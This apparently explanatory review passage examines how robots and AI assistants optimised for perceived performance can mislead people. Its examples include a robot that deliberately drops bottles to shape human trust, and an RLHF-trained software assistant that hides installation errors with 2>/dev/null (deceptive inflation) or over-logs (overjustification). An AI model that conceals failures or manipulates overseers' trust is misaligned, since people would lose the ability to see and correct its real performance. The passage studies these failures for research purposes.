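So far, more trust has meant better performance, because the robot is reliable. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try yields an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, compared with 0 if the person takes over, so trusting the robot now lowers the expected score. They also allowed the robot to drop things on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3.

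The planner that maximised the team's score had the robot start with the can to test the person's trust. If the person let it carry on, the robot inferred that trust was too high and deliberately dropped the bottles, so that the person would step in before the robot reached the glass.

The planner that maximised trust started with the glass. People trust the robot least at the beginning and are most likely to take over then, so they don't see it fail. If they don't take over and the glass breaks, they have less trust to lose. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximised the score. The loss is modest, and the people were simulated, but the result shows how a robot can gain trust by making people less likely to see it fail.

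Under the better policy, the robot drops bottles it can carry perfectly well, which misleads the person about bottles so that they do the right thing with the glass. This works because the model reduces trust to a single number for the whole robot, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. Their arm also couldn't speak, so it couldn't warn people that it tends to drop glasses.

A robot can correct a person's expectations through real failures, without pretending. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), a robot clears a table over several rounds with a partner who doesn't know two of its limits: it can't lift a full bottle at the end of its reach, and it may knock a bin off the table because it doesn't know where another bin stands. If it tries and fails early, the partner may learn to empty the bottle or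 move the bin. The planner weighs the points lost now against the points gained in later rounds. Teams that worked with it did significantly better than teams whose robot assumed that people would adopt its whole plan. The stated aim is that "the robot's perceived capability should match its true capability". This differs from aiming for high perceived performance, because a robot can sometimes bring perceived capability closer to true capability by looking worse.

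### Matching expectations, above a floor

A robot may also surprise people because it knows something they don't. In explicable planning, the robot keeps two models of the task, its own and an estimate of the person's, and looks for a plan that works in its own model and is close to what the person expects. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) notes that such a plan may not be the best one in the robot's own model. The usual method, set out in the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), is to minimise a weighted sum of the plan's cost and its distance from the expected plan.

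In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi (2021) uses trust to avoid this problem. The planner first builds the supervisor's trust, so that the robot can later take the best route, even if it looks strange, without the supervisor stopping it. Both benefit if the robot's model is better than the supervisor's. But a supervisor who trusts the robot monitors it less, so if the robot's model is wrong, the supervisor takes longer to find out.

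Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, worry about what the weighted sum allows. In their example, a robot hands a person a box and can put it down at A or at B. The person expects A, which is closer. A cup stands near A. If it is empty, knocking it over hardly matters. If it is full, the spill could cause an electric shock, and the person can't see from where they are whether it is full. Some invented values for the case of a full cup show the difficulty:

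| Place | Value in the person's model | Value in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 10 |

If the robot adds λ times the person's value to its own, A scores 4 + 10λ and B scores 10 + 6λ, so the robot chooses A, the dangerous place, whenever λ is above 1.5. The two models may measure value on different scales, so a designer can't easily tell which λ is safe.

Hanni and colleagues replace the weight with a floor. The robot does what the person most expects, but only among policies that satisfy

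value of the policy ≥ δ × value of the best policy

in the robot's own model and from every state it might be in. The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.8, the robot needs at least 8 points and has to choose B, however strongly the person expects A. If the cup is empty and A is also worth 10 in the robot's model, the floor permits both places and the robot chooses A. Hanni and colleagues prove that their full search finds every policy that is best in this constrained sense, and report successful trials in simulation and on a physical robot. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) adapts the approach to robots that learn by trial and error, with the aim of limiting risk during learning as well as afterwards.

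How well the floor works depends on the number the designer picks. Walker and colleagues' limit on task cost is the same kind of floor, and it ruled out very little because it was set at twelve times the cost of the best run.

It also depends on how the designer has scaled the values. If the designer adds 90 points to every outcome in the robot's model, the ranking stays the same, but A is now worth 94 and B 100. A is then worth more than 80 percent of the best value, so the robot may put the box beside the full cup. If the best achievable value is negative, no policy can meet a floor with δ below 1. A limit on the number of points lost would avoid both problems, though the designer would still have to decide how many points a shock is worth.

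The robot also measures its own compliance, so if its sensors miss the water, A looks as good as B and passes. Hanni and colleagues assume that the robot has an accurate model and that the model assigns a low value to unsafe behaviour. That is plausible when engineers have written the values by hand for a known workspace, but less so when the values come from a reward model trained on people's ratings. Both sides of the inequality would then measure how good the robot's behaviour looks to the raters, so the floor would limit the loss of perceived performance but not the loss of true performance.

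## Service robots steered by predicted competence ratings

Walker and colleagues' vacuum cleaner gave up some cleaning to look competent, and the more it gave up, the less competent it looked. Two papers try a similar idea on robots that guide people or patrol corridors. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) use a causal model to predict whether a person will find a robot competent, then look for small changes in its motion that should raise the rating. In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) steer a real robot with a reduced version of the same model.

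People are more likely to adopt a museum guide robot that seems competent, but asking visitors for ratings interrupts the tour. A model that predicts the ratings could help the robot detect when it is making a bad impression on visitors without asking them.

### Ratings from a virtual warehouse

Both papers use the SEAN Together dataset. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was collected. Sixty people wearing virtual-reality headsets followed a simulated robot through a warehouse to a destination they didn't know in advance. The robot headed efficiently for the destination for 40 seconds at a time, avoiding collisions, then spent 20 seconds either spinning on the spot or driving the wrong way. Shortly before and after each change in behaviour, the simulation paused and the follower rated the robot's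 competence at navigating from 1 to 5.

Followers generally gave lower ratings to spinning and wrong-way driving. But someone who doesn't know the destination can't see that a robot is moving away from it, and has to infer this from signs such as a sudden turn. So even these ratings measure perceived performance under partial observability.

Diehl and colleagues used 2,964 of the ratings, counting 1 to 3 as low and 4 or 5 as high. Their model describes the eight seconds before each rating by four variables:

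- the robot's angle to the goal at the start (4 ranges);
- how much it turned in total (4 ranges);
- how its angle to the goal changed (11 typical patterns);
- how its distance from the goal changed (10 typical patterns).

The model is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The researchers drew the diagram by hand and filled in the tables from the data. The direction of influence matters because the robot will act on the model. For instance, ratings might be higher when the follower is close to the robot, but moving the follower closer wouldn't necessarily raise the rating. The diagram therefore shows the follower's distance as a result of perceived competence, and the search for better motion does not adjust it.

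To keep the model small, Diehl and colleagues left out walls and pedestrians. Even so, the four variables have 4 × 4 × 11 × 10 = 1,760 possible combinations, which works out at fewer than two ratings per combination. On followers whose ratings it had not seen, the model was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the best earlier method. Its F1 score was 0.78, against 0.73. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many predicted high ratings were really high, and how many real high ratings the model predicted.)

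### Searching for the smallest change

When the model predicts a low rating, the program looks for a replacement motion:

1. It starts from the combination of variables that describes the current motion.
2. It considers every combination that differs by one step in one variable, such as the next range of total turning.
3. It skips any combination that occurs five times or fewer in the data.
4. It accepts the first one for which the predicted probability of a high rating is above 0.9.
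5. If none qualifies, it moves on to combinations two steps away, then three, and so on.

The program tries changes to the motion first and considers a different starting angle only if those fail. It outputs two average patterns, one for position and one for rotation. For example, the robot might get four metres closer to the goal in eight seconds while turning to face it.

Stopping at the first acceptable motion limits how hard the program optimises, but small samples can still cause errors. If the table records the share of high ratings, a combination with six ratings passes only if all six were high, because five out of six is 83 percent, which is below the threshold. A motion that earns high ratings 70 percent of the time would still pass about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶), so some of the accepted motions may have passed by chance.

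### How online raters judged the new motion

Diehl and colleagues tested the replacement motions on 80 people recruited online, who watched top-down videos in which arrows represented the robot, the follower and other pedestrians. Each person saw ten scenarios, with both the original and the new motion, and guessed how competent the follower had found the robot. Half of the participants saw scenarios in which the model had correctly predicted a low rating, and the other half saw scenarios in which its prediction had been wrong.

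| Model's prediction of a low rating | Original motion | New motion |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.96 | 3.59 |
| Wrong | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Both increases were statistically significant. The first is large, at 83 percent, but the dataset contains spins and wrong turns that researchers programmed to look bad. A robot that stops spinning and heads for the goal looks better because it is doing better, so perceived and true performance should rise together in this fairly easy test.

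The second row is harder to interpret. The model was wrong about these runs, which the people following the robot had rated 4 or 5. Online raters gave the same runs an average of 2.69. They preferred the new motion, but their average of 3.42 for it was still below every follower's rating of the original. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the model had found extra cases in which an average user would want a correction. The online raters may also have been judging something different, since they looked down on a map with the goal marked, while the followers were on the ground and didn't know the goal.

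Some evidence supports the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues had asked 100 people to guess followers' competence ratings from similar top-down plots, and the guesses were off by about one point on average. *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared people who took part in tasks with a robot and people who watched first-person recordings of them. When the task was to follow a real robot, viewers rated its competence 5.05 on a seven-point scale, while participants rated it 4.65. In another task, where the robot led people to pictures and waited while they inspected them, participants gave the higher ratings. The effects were small, but they went in opposite directions, so researchers can't correct viewers' ratings by a fixed amount.

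The new motions also fell short of the search's target of 90 percent of ratings being 4 or 5. Meeting it would have required an average rating of at least 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, which neither group reached. One reason may be that the videos reused the follower's original movements, so the robot sometimes pulled away from a follower who was still reacting to the old motion. This may have made it look hasty.

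In one of the 20 scenarios, the new motion made the robot turn and drive at a wall instead of around it. Diehl and colleagues attribute this to the model not including walls and describe the negative effects as minimal. One case in 20 is too few to establish a rate. If the scenarios are typical, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent.

### The same model in a real corridor

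Liang and colleagues moved the model to TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, which drove around their laboratory and the corridors outside. Nobody was following this robot, so they removed two variables from the model: the follower's distance and the clarity of the robot's intentions. Neither affects the competence prediction, so they left the rest of the model unchanged and did not retrain it.

The researchers first used the model only to score recorded runs. The robot made 60 runs with its standard navigation software: 20 in a straight line, 20 around a corner and 20 with people passing or standing in its way. The researchers cut the runs into 287 eight-second windows and compared predicted competence with four measures of navigation.

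| Measure | Definition | Rank correlation with predicted competence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed progress | Share of time steps in which the robot gets closer to the goal | 0.80 |
| Path efficiency | Straight-line distance divided by distance travelled | 0.60 |
| Stop ratio | Share of time steps in which the robot hardly moves | −0.84 |
| Path irregularity | Turning beyond the minimum needed, per metre | −0.32 |

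All four correlations have the right sign, but they are partly built in because the model's inputs include the change in distance from the goal and the amount of turning. A model that gives higher scores for approaching the goal will correlate with a measure of progress towards it. The correlations are good evidence that the model still works as intended on a different robot, but weaker evidence that it recognises good navigation. Liang and colleagues also discarded windows with a predicted probability of zero, reasoning that the model didn't cover those motions.

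As a second check, they themselves labelled 57 of the windows as competent or not and measured agreement with the model's labels using Cohen's kappa, κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model's labels depend on the predicted probability required for a window to count as competent.

| Type of run | Kappa at threshold 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
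|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Corner | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Obstacle | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| All runs together | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

If chance agreement is 50 percent, a kappa of 0.88 means that the model and the labels agree on 94 percent of windows. At a threshold of 0.9, which Diehl and colleagues set for replacement motions, agreement almost disappears except on straight runs. Raising the threshold can only change classifications from competent to incompetent, so at 0.9 the model must be classifying as incompetent many windows that the researchers judged competent.

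The high agreement at 0.5 and 0.6 comes from few windows, labelled by the people who were testing the model. Zhang and colleagues tested the move from virtual to real robots more strictly, using a different kind of model trained on the same dataset. They asked 45 passers-by on a university campus to follow a real robot and rate it. The model's F1 score for competence was 0.69 on new followers in virtual reality but 0.56 on the passers-by.

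### Letting the model steer

Liang and colleagues then gave the model partial control of the robot. The program predicts the robot's path for the next eight seconds by assuming its speed and turning rate stay constant. If the predicted probability of a high rating is below 0.5, the program searches for a better motion, applies it for one second and checks again. Otherwise, the standard software controls the robot. To avoid abrupt movements, the researchers limited the model's commands to 10 centimetres per second.

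They made ten runs of each kind with the model and repeated them with the standard software alone, using the same starting points and goals. The model intervened about 5 times per straight run, 10 per corner run and 9 per obstacle run. Each cell below gives the result with the standard software alone, then with the model.

| Measure | Better when | Straight | Corner | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
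| Goal-directed progress | Higher | 0.992 → 0.991 | 0.724 → 0.940 | 0.870 → 0.976 |
| Path efficiency | Higher | 0.981 → 0.979 | 0.972 → 0.876 | 0.869 → 0.966 |
| Stop ratio | Lower | 0.012 → 0.057 | 0.474 → 0.107 | 0.118 → 0.077 |
| Path irregularity | Lower | 0.0 → 0.021 | 0.0 → 0.142 | 1.414 → 0.054 |
| Predicted competence | Higher | 92.85% → 81.48% | 25.0% → 65.22% | 74.07% → 87.88% |

Every measure improved on runs with obstacles but got slightly worse on straight runs, where predicted competence fell by 11 points even though the model's interventions were meant to raise it. Liang and colleagues explain that the standard software was already close to ideal on straight runs, and that the model reacted to small deviations in the predicted path.

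At corners, two of the four navigation measures improved and two, path efficiency and path irregularity, got worse. The paper's text lists path irregularity among the improvements, but its table shows an increase from 0.0 to 0.142, and higher is worse. The decline in performance may be partly harmless, because the standard software had the robot standing still for almost half the time, and a robot that gets round a corner has to take a longer path than the straight line between its start and end points.

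Predicted competence rose sharply at corners and around obstacles, but the search had used the same score to select the motions. The score would therefore tend to rise whether or not people liked the result, as it did with Walker and colleagues' vacuum cleaner. Nobody rated Liang and colleagues' steered runs, so perceived performance in the real corridor is unknown.

The four navigation measures give more independent evidence, but they leave out speed. The program samples the robot's position every 0.2 seconds and counts it as stopped if it has moved less than 6 millimetres, equivalent to 3 centimetres per second. A robot moving slowly but steadily towards the goal at the model's top speed of 10 centimetres per second would have a perfect stop ratio and perfect goal-directed progress. One that waited two seconds for someone to pass and then drove off quickly would score worse on both, even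 if it arrived first. Liang and colleagues don't report travel times.

The measures also ignore how close the robot comes to people. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, asked 70 people to rate top-down animations of 24 runs by a real robot for friendliness, smoothness, unobtrusiveness and foresight. Of eleven common measurements, those that tracked the ratings best were distance from the nearest person, time spent very close to or at a comfortable distance from people, time to reach the goal, and average speed. None of these is among Liang and colleagues' four. (Trepella and colleagues call for new measurements too, since the existing ones hardly captured smoothness.)

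Liang and colleagues kept only runs that reached the goal, plus one that nearly did. They don't say how many they dropped. If the model sometimes drove the robot into a dead end or up against a wall, those runs would be missing from the averages.

The model sometimes steered the robot close to a wall or straight towards one. Liang and colleagues report this as a limitation, though they also say that the model generally made motion around obstacles safer. The paper doesn't measure clearance or collisions, so readers can't weigh one observation against the other. They propose, but haven't tested, a filter that would let the model intervene only when the obstacle map shows enough free space around the robot, for example within a minimum radius. The filter would probably make the robot safer, but it might also switch the model off at corners and near obstacles, where the model helped most.

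### The case for the proxy

Liang and colleagues reasonably conclude that "competence can be a useful proxy" for navigation performance. A model trained on a virtual robot in a warehouse worked on a different robot in a real building without retraining. It detected when the robot was hesitating at a corner, and interventions based on its predictions got the robot moving. Designers can also inspect the model by looking up which motion led to a low prediction. Someone following a robot sees much of what matters about its navigation, so looking competent and being competent will often go together. Zhang and colleagues suggest also using such predictions as training rewards and having the robot ask people directly when a prediction is low.

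These arguments support using the model to flag bad runs more than using it as the robot's objective. The model can still be a useful alarm if it misses a few bad runs, but a robot that acts on its predictions may move into situations where those predictions are wrong.

### Why walls were the weak point

A person following a robot can see it drive at a wall, and would presumably rate it as less competent. The observer model can't predict that lower rating because it has no information about walls. The failure is therefore mostly prediction error, as the first section uses the term.

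More ratings from the same warehouse would do little to correct the model's error. The robot there used a planner that avoided collisions, even when it was driving the wrong way. When it drove straight towards the goal, the way was usually clear, and followers rated it as competent. The model learned that driving straight at the goal looks competent, but not that this depends on the way being clear. Diehl and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out walls and pedestrians breaks a standard assumption of causal models, that no unobserved factor affects both the supposed cause and its effect.

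The missing factor matters to roboticists. For *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?*, Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez (2024) interviewed specialists from industry and universities. Avoiding collisions was the only measure that every interviewee considered important. Tsoi and colleagues recommend ensuring safety first and then choosing other measures to suit the application.

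Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about objectives that omit something people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes and make four assumptions:

- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible. C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
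- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's objective is continuous and rises with some of the attributes, but ignores at least one.

If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were still higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, so it would not have finished optimising.

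This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which it will be. Suppose that for every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, optimising an incomplete objective eventually leaves the person at or below that level, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee covers every incomplete objective only if the condition on the sets holds.

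A robot with two attributes shows how this works. Let p be its progress and s its safety, where s = 0 means brushing the wall and negative values mean increasingly hard collisions. Suppose that faster and more direct routes cost safety, so that p + s ≤ 4, and that the person's utility is

U = −8(2^−p + 2^−s)

Each extra unit of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before, which satisfies the theorem's condition. The robot starts at p = 0 and its objective is p alone.

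| Progress p | Safety s | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −8.5 |
| 1 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | −5 |
| 4 | 0 | −8.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −16.25 |
| 6 | −2 | −32.1 |

The first two steps help the person, so the objective looks sound in early tests. After that, each step reduces safety by more than the added progress is worth. If brushing the wall is the worst that can happen, the robot stops at p = 4, where the person is no better off than at the start. The loss can keep growing if hard collisions are possible, up to the harm done by the hardest one.

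The two navigation systems optimise less relentlessly than this. Diehl and colleagues' search stops at the first acceptable motion, and Liang and colleagues' robot moves slowly and spends part of its time under standard obstacle-avoidance software. The theorem therefore doesn't predict unlimited harm here, but it explains where the problems appeared. In an empty straight corridor, progress and clearance don't compete, so leaving clearance out of the objective does no harm. When a wall stands between the robot and its goal, the most direct motion reduces clearance, and the objective doesn't discourage this.

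One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the robot's objective is a real gain. The proposed free-space filter is a rough version of this for one attribute, and works somewhat like the floors on true performance in the previous section. Attributes that nobody has thought to list are harder to protect.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective as the robot works. At the start of the example, a little more progress is worth 16 times as much as the same amount of safety, so p is a good objective. At p = 2, equal small increases in the two are worth the same, and the person should stop the robot or change its instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revisions can keep improving the person's situation, as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough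 for the person to respond. But in their model the person sees the complete state before each revision. Someone who could see the robot's progress but not its distance from the wall would have no reason to stop at p = 2.

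## A software assistant that hides its error messages

A person can correct a robot's objective only if they can see what the robot is neglecting. Lang and colleagues analyse RLHF when the policy observes everything but the person giving feedback sees only part of it. Their running example is a software assistant that installs programs by typing commands. A person compares two runs at a time by reading their logs, which contain the messages the commands produced.

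The assistant first installs a driver for a graphics card. It then has three options. It can stop. It can try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs do calculations on the graphics card, in which case the log shows whether the installation worked. Or it can add `2>/dev/null` to the same command, which discards error messages, so the log still shows a successful installation but not a failed one.

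The log shows only that the driver was installed, both when a failure is hidden and when the assistant stops after installing the driver. We call this a quiet log.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Driver installed | 1 |
| CUDA installed, with either command | 10 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −5 |
| CUDA fails and the error is hidden | −5 − r |

The penalty r ≥ 0 measures how much the person minds the concealment, beyond the failure itself. The probability that CUDA installs successfully is p.

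### How a run looks to the person

The return G of a run is the total of its points. The person doesn't see the run s, only its log O(s). From the log they form a belief B, which gives a probability to each run s′ that might have happened, and they value the log at the average return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all runs s′

Let p_H be the person's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when they read a quiet log. To them, the quiet log is worth

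(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

With r = 1 and a suspicion of 50 percent, the person rates the run at −2 points. If the assistant stopped, the run was worth 1 and the person underrated it by 3. If it hid a failure, the run was worth −5 and the person overrated it by 3.

Lang and colleagues split the error into overestimation and underestimation. A run's overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. A policy's J, J_obs, E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of G, G_obs, E⁺ and E⁻ over the runs it produces.

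### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Both failures are defined by comparison with a truly best policy, one with the highest J:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher than the best policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its E⁻ and its J are both lower than the best policy's.

In *33*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) interviewed Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, who illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is taking a detour through the living room with the broom so that the parents look up from the television and see the child cleaning. The detour makes their beliefs more accurate, but the cleaning takes longer and they miss part of their programme. Filan compared this to costly signalling in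 economics, where people give something up to prove a good quality they really have, but Emmons pointed out that here the person receiving the signal is the one who gives something up.

Neither definition mentions intent. Emmons also explained why the comparison is with the best policy and not the most informative one. A robot that read page 79 of the phone book aloud would improve your beliefs, but nobody would call a robot deceptive for standing still and leaving you ignorant of what is on that page. The team considered letting researchers plug in any reference policy, but decided against it because the choice changes the meaning of the definition so much.

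Filan pointed out that, under this comparison, a policy can mislead people without showing deceptive inflation if the best policy leaves them with equally false beliefs.

### Why one of the two must occur

The main theorem concerns a policy that RLHF counts as best although a truly better one exists. Such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and colleagues assume the following:

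- The person compares logs by how much they seem to be worth, using the choice rule from the first section, and the learner has unlimited comparisons.
- A given state of the computer always produces the same messages.
- The learner wrongly assumes that the person saw the whole run.
- Training finds a policy with the highest possible J_obs.
- The truly best policy does not also have the highest J_obs.

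The last condition rules out ties, since deceptive inflation requires a strictly higher J_obs. None of the conditions requires the person's beliefs to be reasonable.

The proof is short. For any run, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaged over runs, this becomes

E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for the trained policy. The left-hand side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. If E⁺ is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If E⁻ is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

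This refines the first section's inequality on evaluation error by splitting the error into its two parts. It classifies failures but doesn't predict when they will happen or how bad they will be. Lang and colleagues extend the argument from RLHF with a separate reward model to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Emmons expects the same trade-off in any process that maximises how good people believe the world to be.

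### How much suspicion stops the hiding

With the points above, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | 1 − p_H(5 + r) |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 11 − 15(1 − p) | 11 − 15(1 − p) |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 11 − (15 + r)(1 − p) | 11 − (1 − p)(10 + p_H(5 + r)) |

Attempting the installation is worthwhile when 10p − 5(1 − p) is positive, so when p is above one third. Logging errors is then truly best, provided r is above zero. To find out which command training will favour, subtract its J_obs from that of the hiding policy:

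(1 − p) · (5 − p_H(5 + r))

Hiding the error looks better to the person whenever p_H < 5/(5 + r). A visible failure lowers the person's estimate by 5 points, while a hidden one lowers it by p_H(5 + r), the amount by which suspicion reduces the value of a log that shows no error. The condition doesn't depend on the chance of success because the two commands differ only when the installation fails.

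If r = 1, the assistant stops benefiting from hiding error messages when suspicion reaches 83 percent. The threshold falls to 50 percent for r = 5 and 10 percent for r = 45, so people who strongly dislike concealment need much less suspicion to prevent it.

At p = 0.5, r = 1 and a suspicion of 50 percent, logging errors is worth 3.5 points and hiding them is worth 3. But hiding them looks worth 4.5 points to the human observer, so training selects it. This is deceptive inflation, and the observer overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1.5 points on average.

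When CUDA is unlikely to install, suspicion causes a different problem. At p = 0.1, the best policy is to stop after the driver. With r = 1 and a suspicion of 90 percent:

| Policy | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The person is suspicious enough that the assistant gains nothing by hiding errors, but they are just as suspicious of an assistant that sensibly stopped. Training therefore selects the policy that attempts an installation with a 90 percent chance of failure and logs the result. This is overjustification, and it leaves the person 3.5 points worse off.

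Making the observer less suspicious wouldn't help, because the hiding policy always looks better than stopping, by p(10 + p_H(5 + r)). A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, and a success leaves a better one. When p is above zero and below one third, RLHF won't select the best policy at any level of suspicion.

### How much trust stops the verbose logging

In the second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the ordinary command reports only errors, so a successful installation prints nothing. The assistant can add a `--verbose` flag to print the details, but the person would rather not read a long log.

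A successful installation is worth 5 points, or 5 − r with verbose logging, and a failure costs 1. Here a quiet log, one that confirms Python and nothing else, can mean that NumPy installed silently or that the assistant never tried. Let p_D be the person's trust, the probability they give to a silent success. Leaving out the points for Python, which all three policies earn:

| Policy | J | J_obs |
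|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 5p_D |
| Install NumPy with the ordinary command | 6p − 1 | 5p · p_D − (1 − p) |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | (6 − r)p − 1 | (6 − r)p − 1 |

Verbose logging looks better than stopping as long as

p_D < ((6 − r)p − 1) / 5

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 30 percent. Training selects verbose logging below the threshold and stopping above it. Verbose logging leaves the person half a point worse off on average than the ordinary command. When the assistant stops, it gets credit for a silent installation without risking a visible failure, and the person loses 2 points.

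The ordinary command is the best policy here, but if the installation sometimes fails, the command can't look best at any level of trust, because its successes look no better than stopping and its failures look worse.

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training a simple learner on a simulated person's choices, with many combinations of r and belief. In the CUDA example, the learner switched policies exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four cases, where it chose verbose logging although the theory predicted stopping. This is probably because the learner assigned points to individual states of the computer. Some assignment of points reproduces how every log looks to the person in the CUDA example, but none does in the NumPy example.

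### What the labels can hide

When the person's trust is 90 percent and the assistant stops after Python, its behaviour counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It is deceptive inflation because the person credits the assistant with work it didn't do. The ordinary command produces a little underestimation error because the person doubts some of its successes. An assistant that never installs NumPy has no such successes to doubt, so it avoids this error and meets the definition of overjustification, even though it does nothing to justify its work to the person.

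In a variation on one of Lang and colleagues' examples, training can produce a policy that is better than it looks but still not the best. Suppose a person can't tell an excellent result (10 points) from a disastrous one (−100), or a good result (6) from a fair one (4). If they consider both possibilities equally likely in each case, they value either result in the first pair at −45 and either result in the second at 5. Training therefore avoids the excellent result and may settle on the good one. The person then underrates the policy by 1 point, and it is 4 points worse than the best policy.

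Training can also favour policies that conceal bad luck. In another example, some runs start in a bad state through no fault of the policy. The policy could collect a small bonus from there, but that would reveal the bad start. The policy with the highest J_obs forgoes the bonus so that the observer can't rule out a better start. When the start is lucky, the policy may give up some reward to show this.

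Filan wondered whether overjustification is so bad, since someone designing a robot's next version might be glad that the current one goes out of its way to show what it is doing. Emmons largely agreed, and regards overjustification as a loss people incur by being cautious rather than a new danger. Emmons also sees some hope in it, because the same training that rewards hiding failures also rewards revealing successes. In the examples, the loss ranges from half a point for some verbose logging to 3.5 points for an installation that will probably fail.

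### Crediting feedback to what the person believed

The problem arises partly because the learner assumes the person saw the whole run. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the person's preferences a learner could recover if it knew the person's beliefs. In Emmons's example, a faulty screen swaps red and blue, and a person viewing it says they prefer blue. A learner that doesn't know about the fault concludes that the person likes blue, while one that does know concludes that they like red.

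The correction can work even when the person is uncertain. Suppose action a is worth −1 point and action b is worth 2, the two are equally likely, and a sensor reports the wrong one a third of the time. A person who knows all this will value a report of a at (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0, and a report of b at 1. Their choices reveal a difference of one point. A learner given the sensor's error rate can solve the two equations for the two unknown values and find the true difference of three.

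You can't work out the separate values of two outcomes if they always come in the same proportions. If a shop sells apples and pears only in bags containing two of each, you can learn the price of a bag from the receipts, but not the price of an apple. Similarly, if a person always regards two outcomes as equally likely, you can learn only the average value of the two from their choices.

This happens in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the command hides errors. Suppose the person considers the two kinds of success equally likely. Both are actually worth 10 points, but if a success without hidden errors were worth −90 and one with hidden errors 110, the average would still be 10 and the person would make the same choices. A learner that inferred the second pair of values would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of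 the person's beliefs. The quiet log has the same problem, as Emmons explained to Filan, because the feedback is always the same whether the assistant stops or hides a failure.

To put this in algebra, write the person's beliefs as a matrix B with a row for each log and a column for each run, so that B·G lists what each log seems to be worth. Write Γ for the matrix that adds up the points for individual states into the return of each run, so that G = Γ·R. Unlimited comparisons reveal B·G up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits the comparisons exactly when it has the form

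G + G′ + c, where B·G′ = 0 and G′ = Γ·R′ for some R′

The constant c doesn't affect which policy is best. The ambiguity is the set of possible changes G′. If B·G′ = 0, the change averages to zero under the person's beliefs for every log, so it doesn't affect their choices. The other condition means that the change could come from giving different points to individual states.

The second condition is what saves the NumPy example. The quiet log mixes a silent success with stopping after Python, so on its own it can't reveal the value of either. But stopping after Python has a value that the learner can work out from other logs, all of them unambiguous:

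value of Python, then stop = value of Python, then a visible NumPy failure − value of a visible NumPy failure without Python + value of doing nothing

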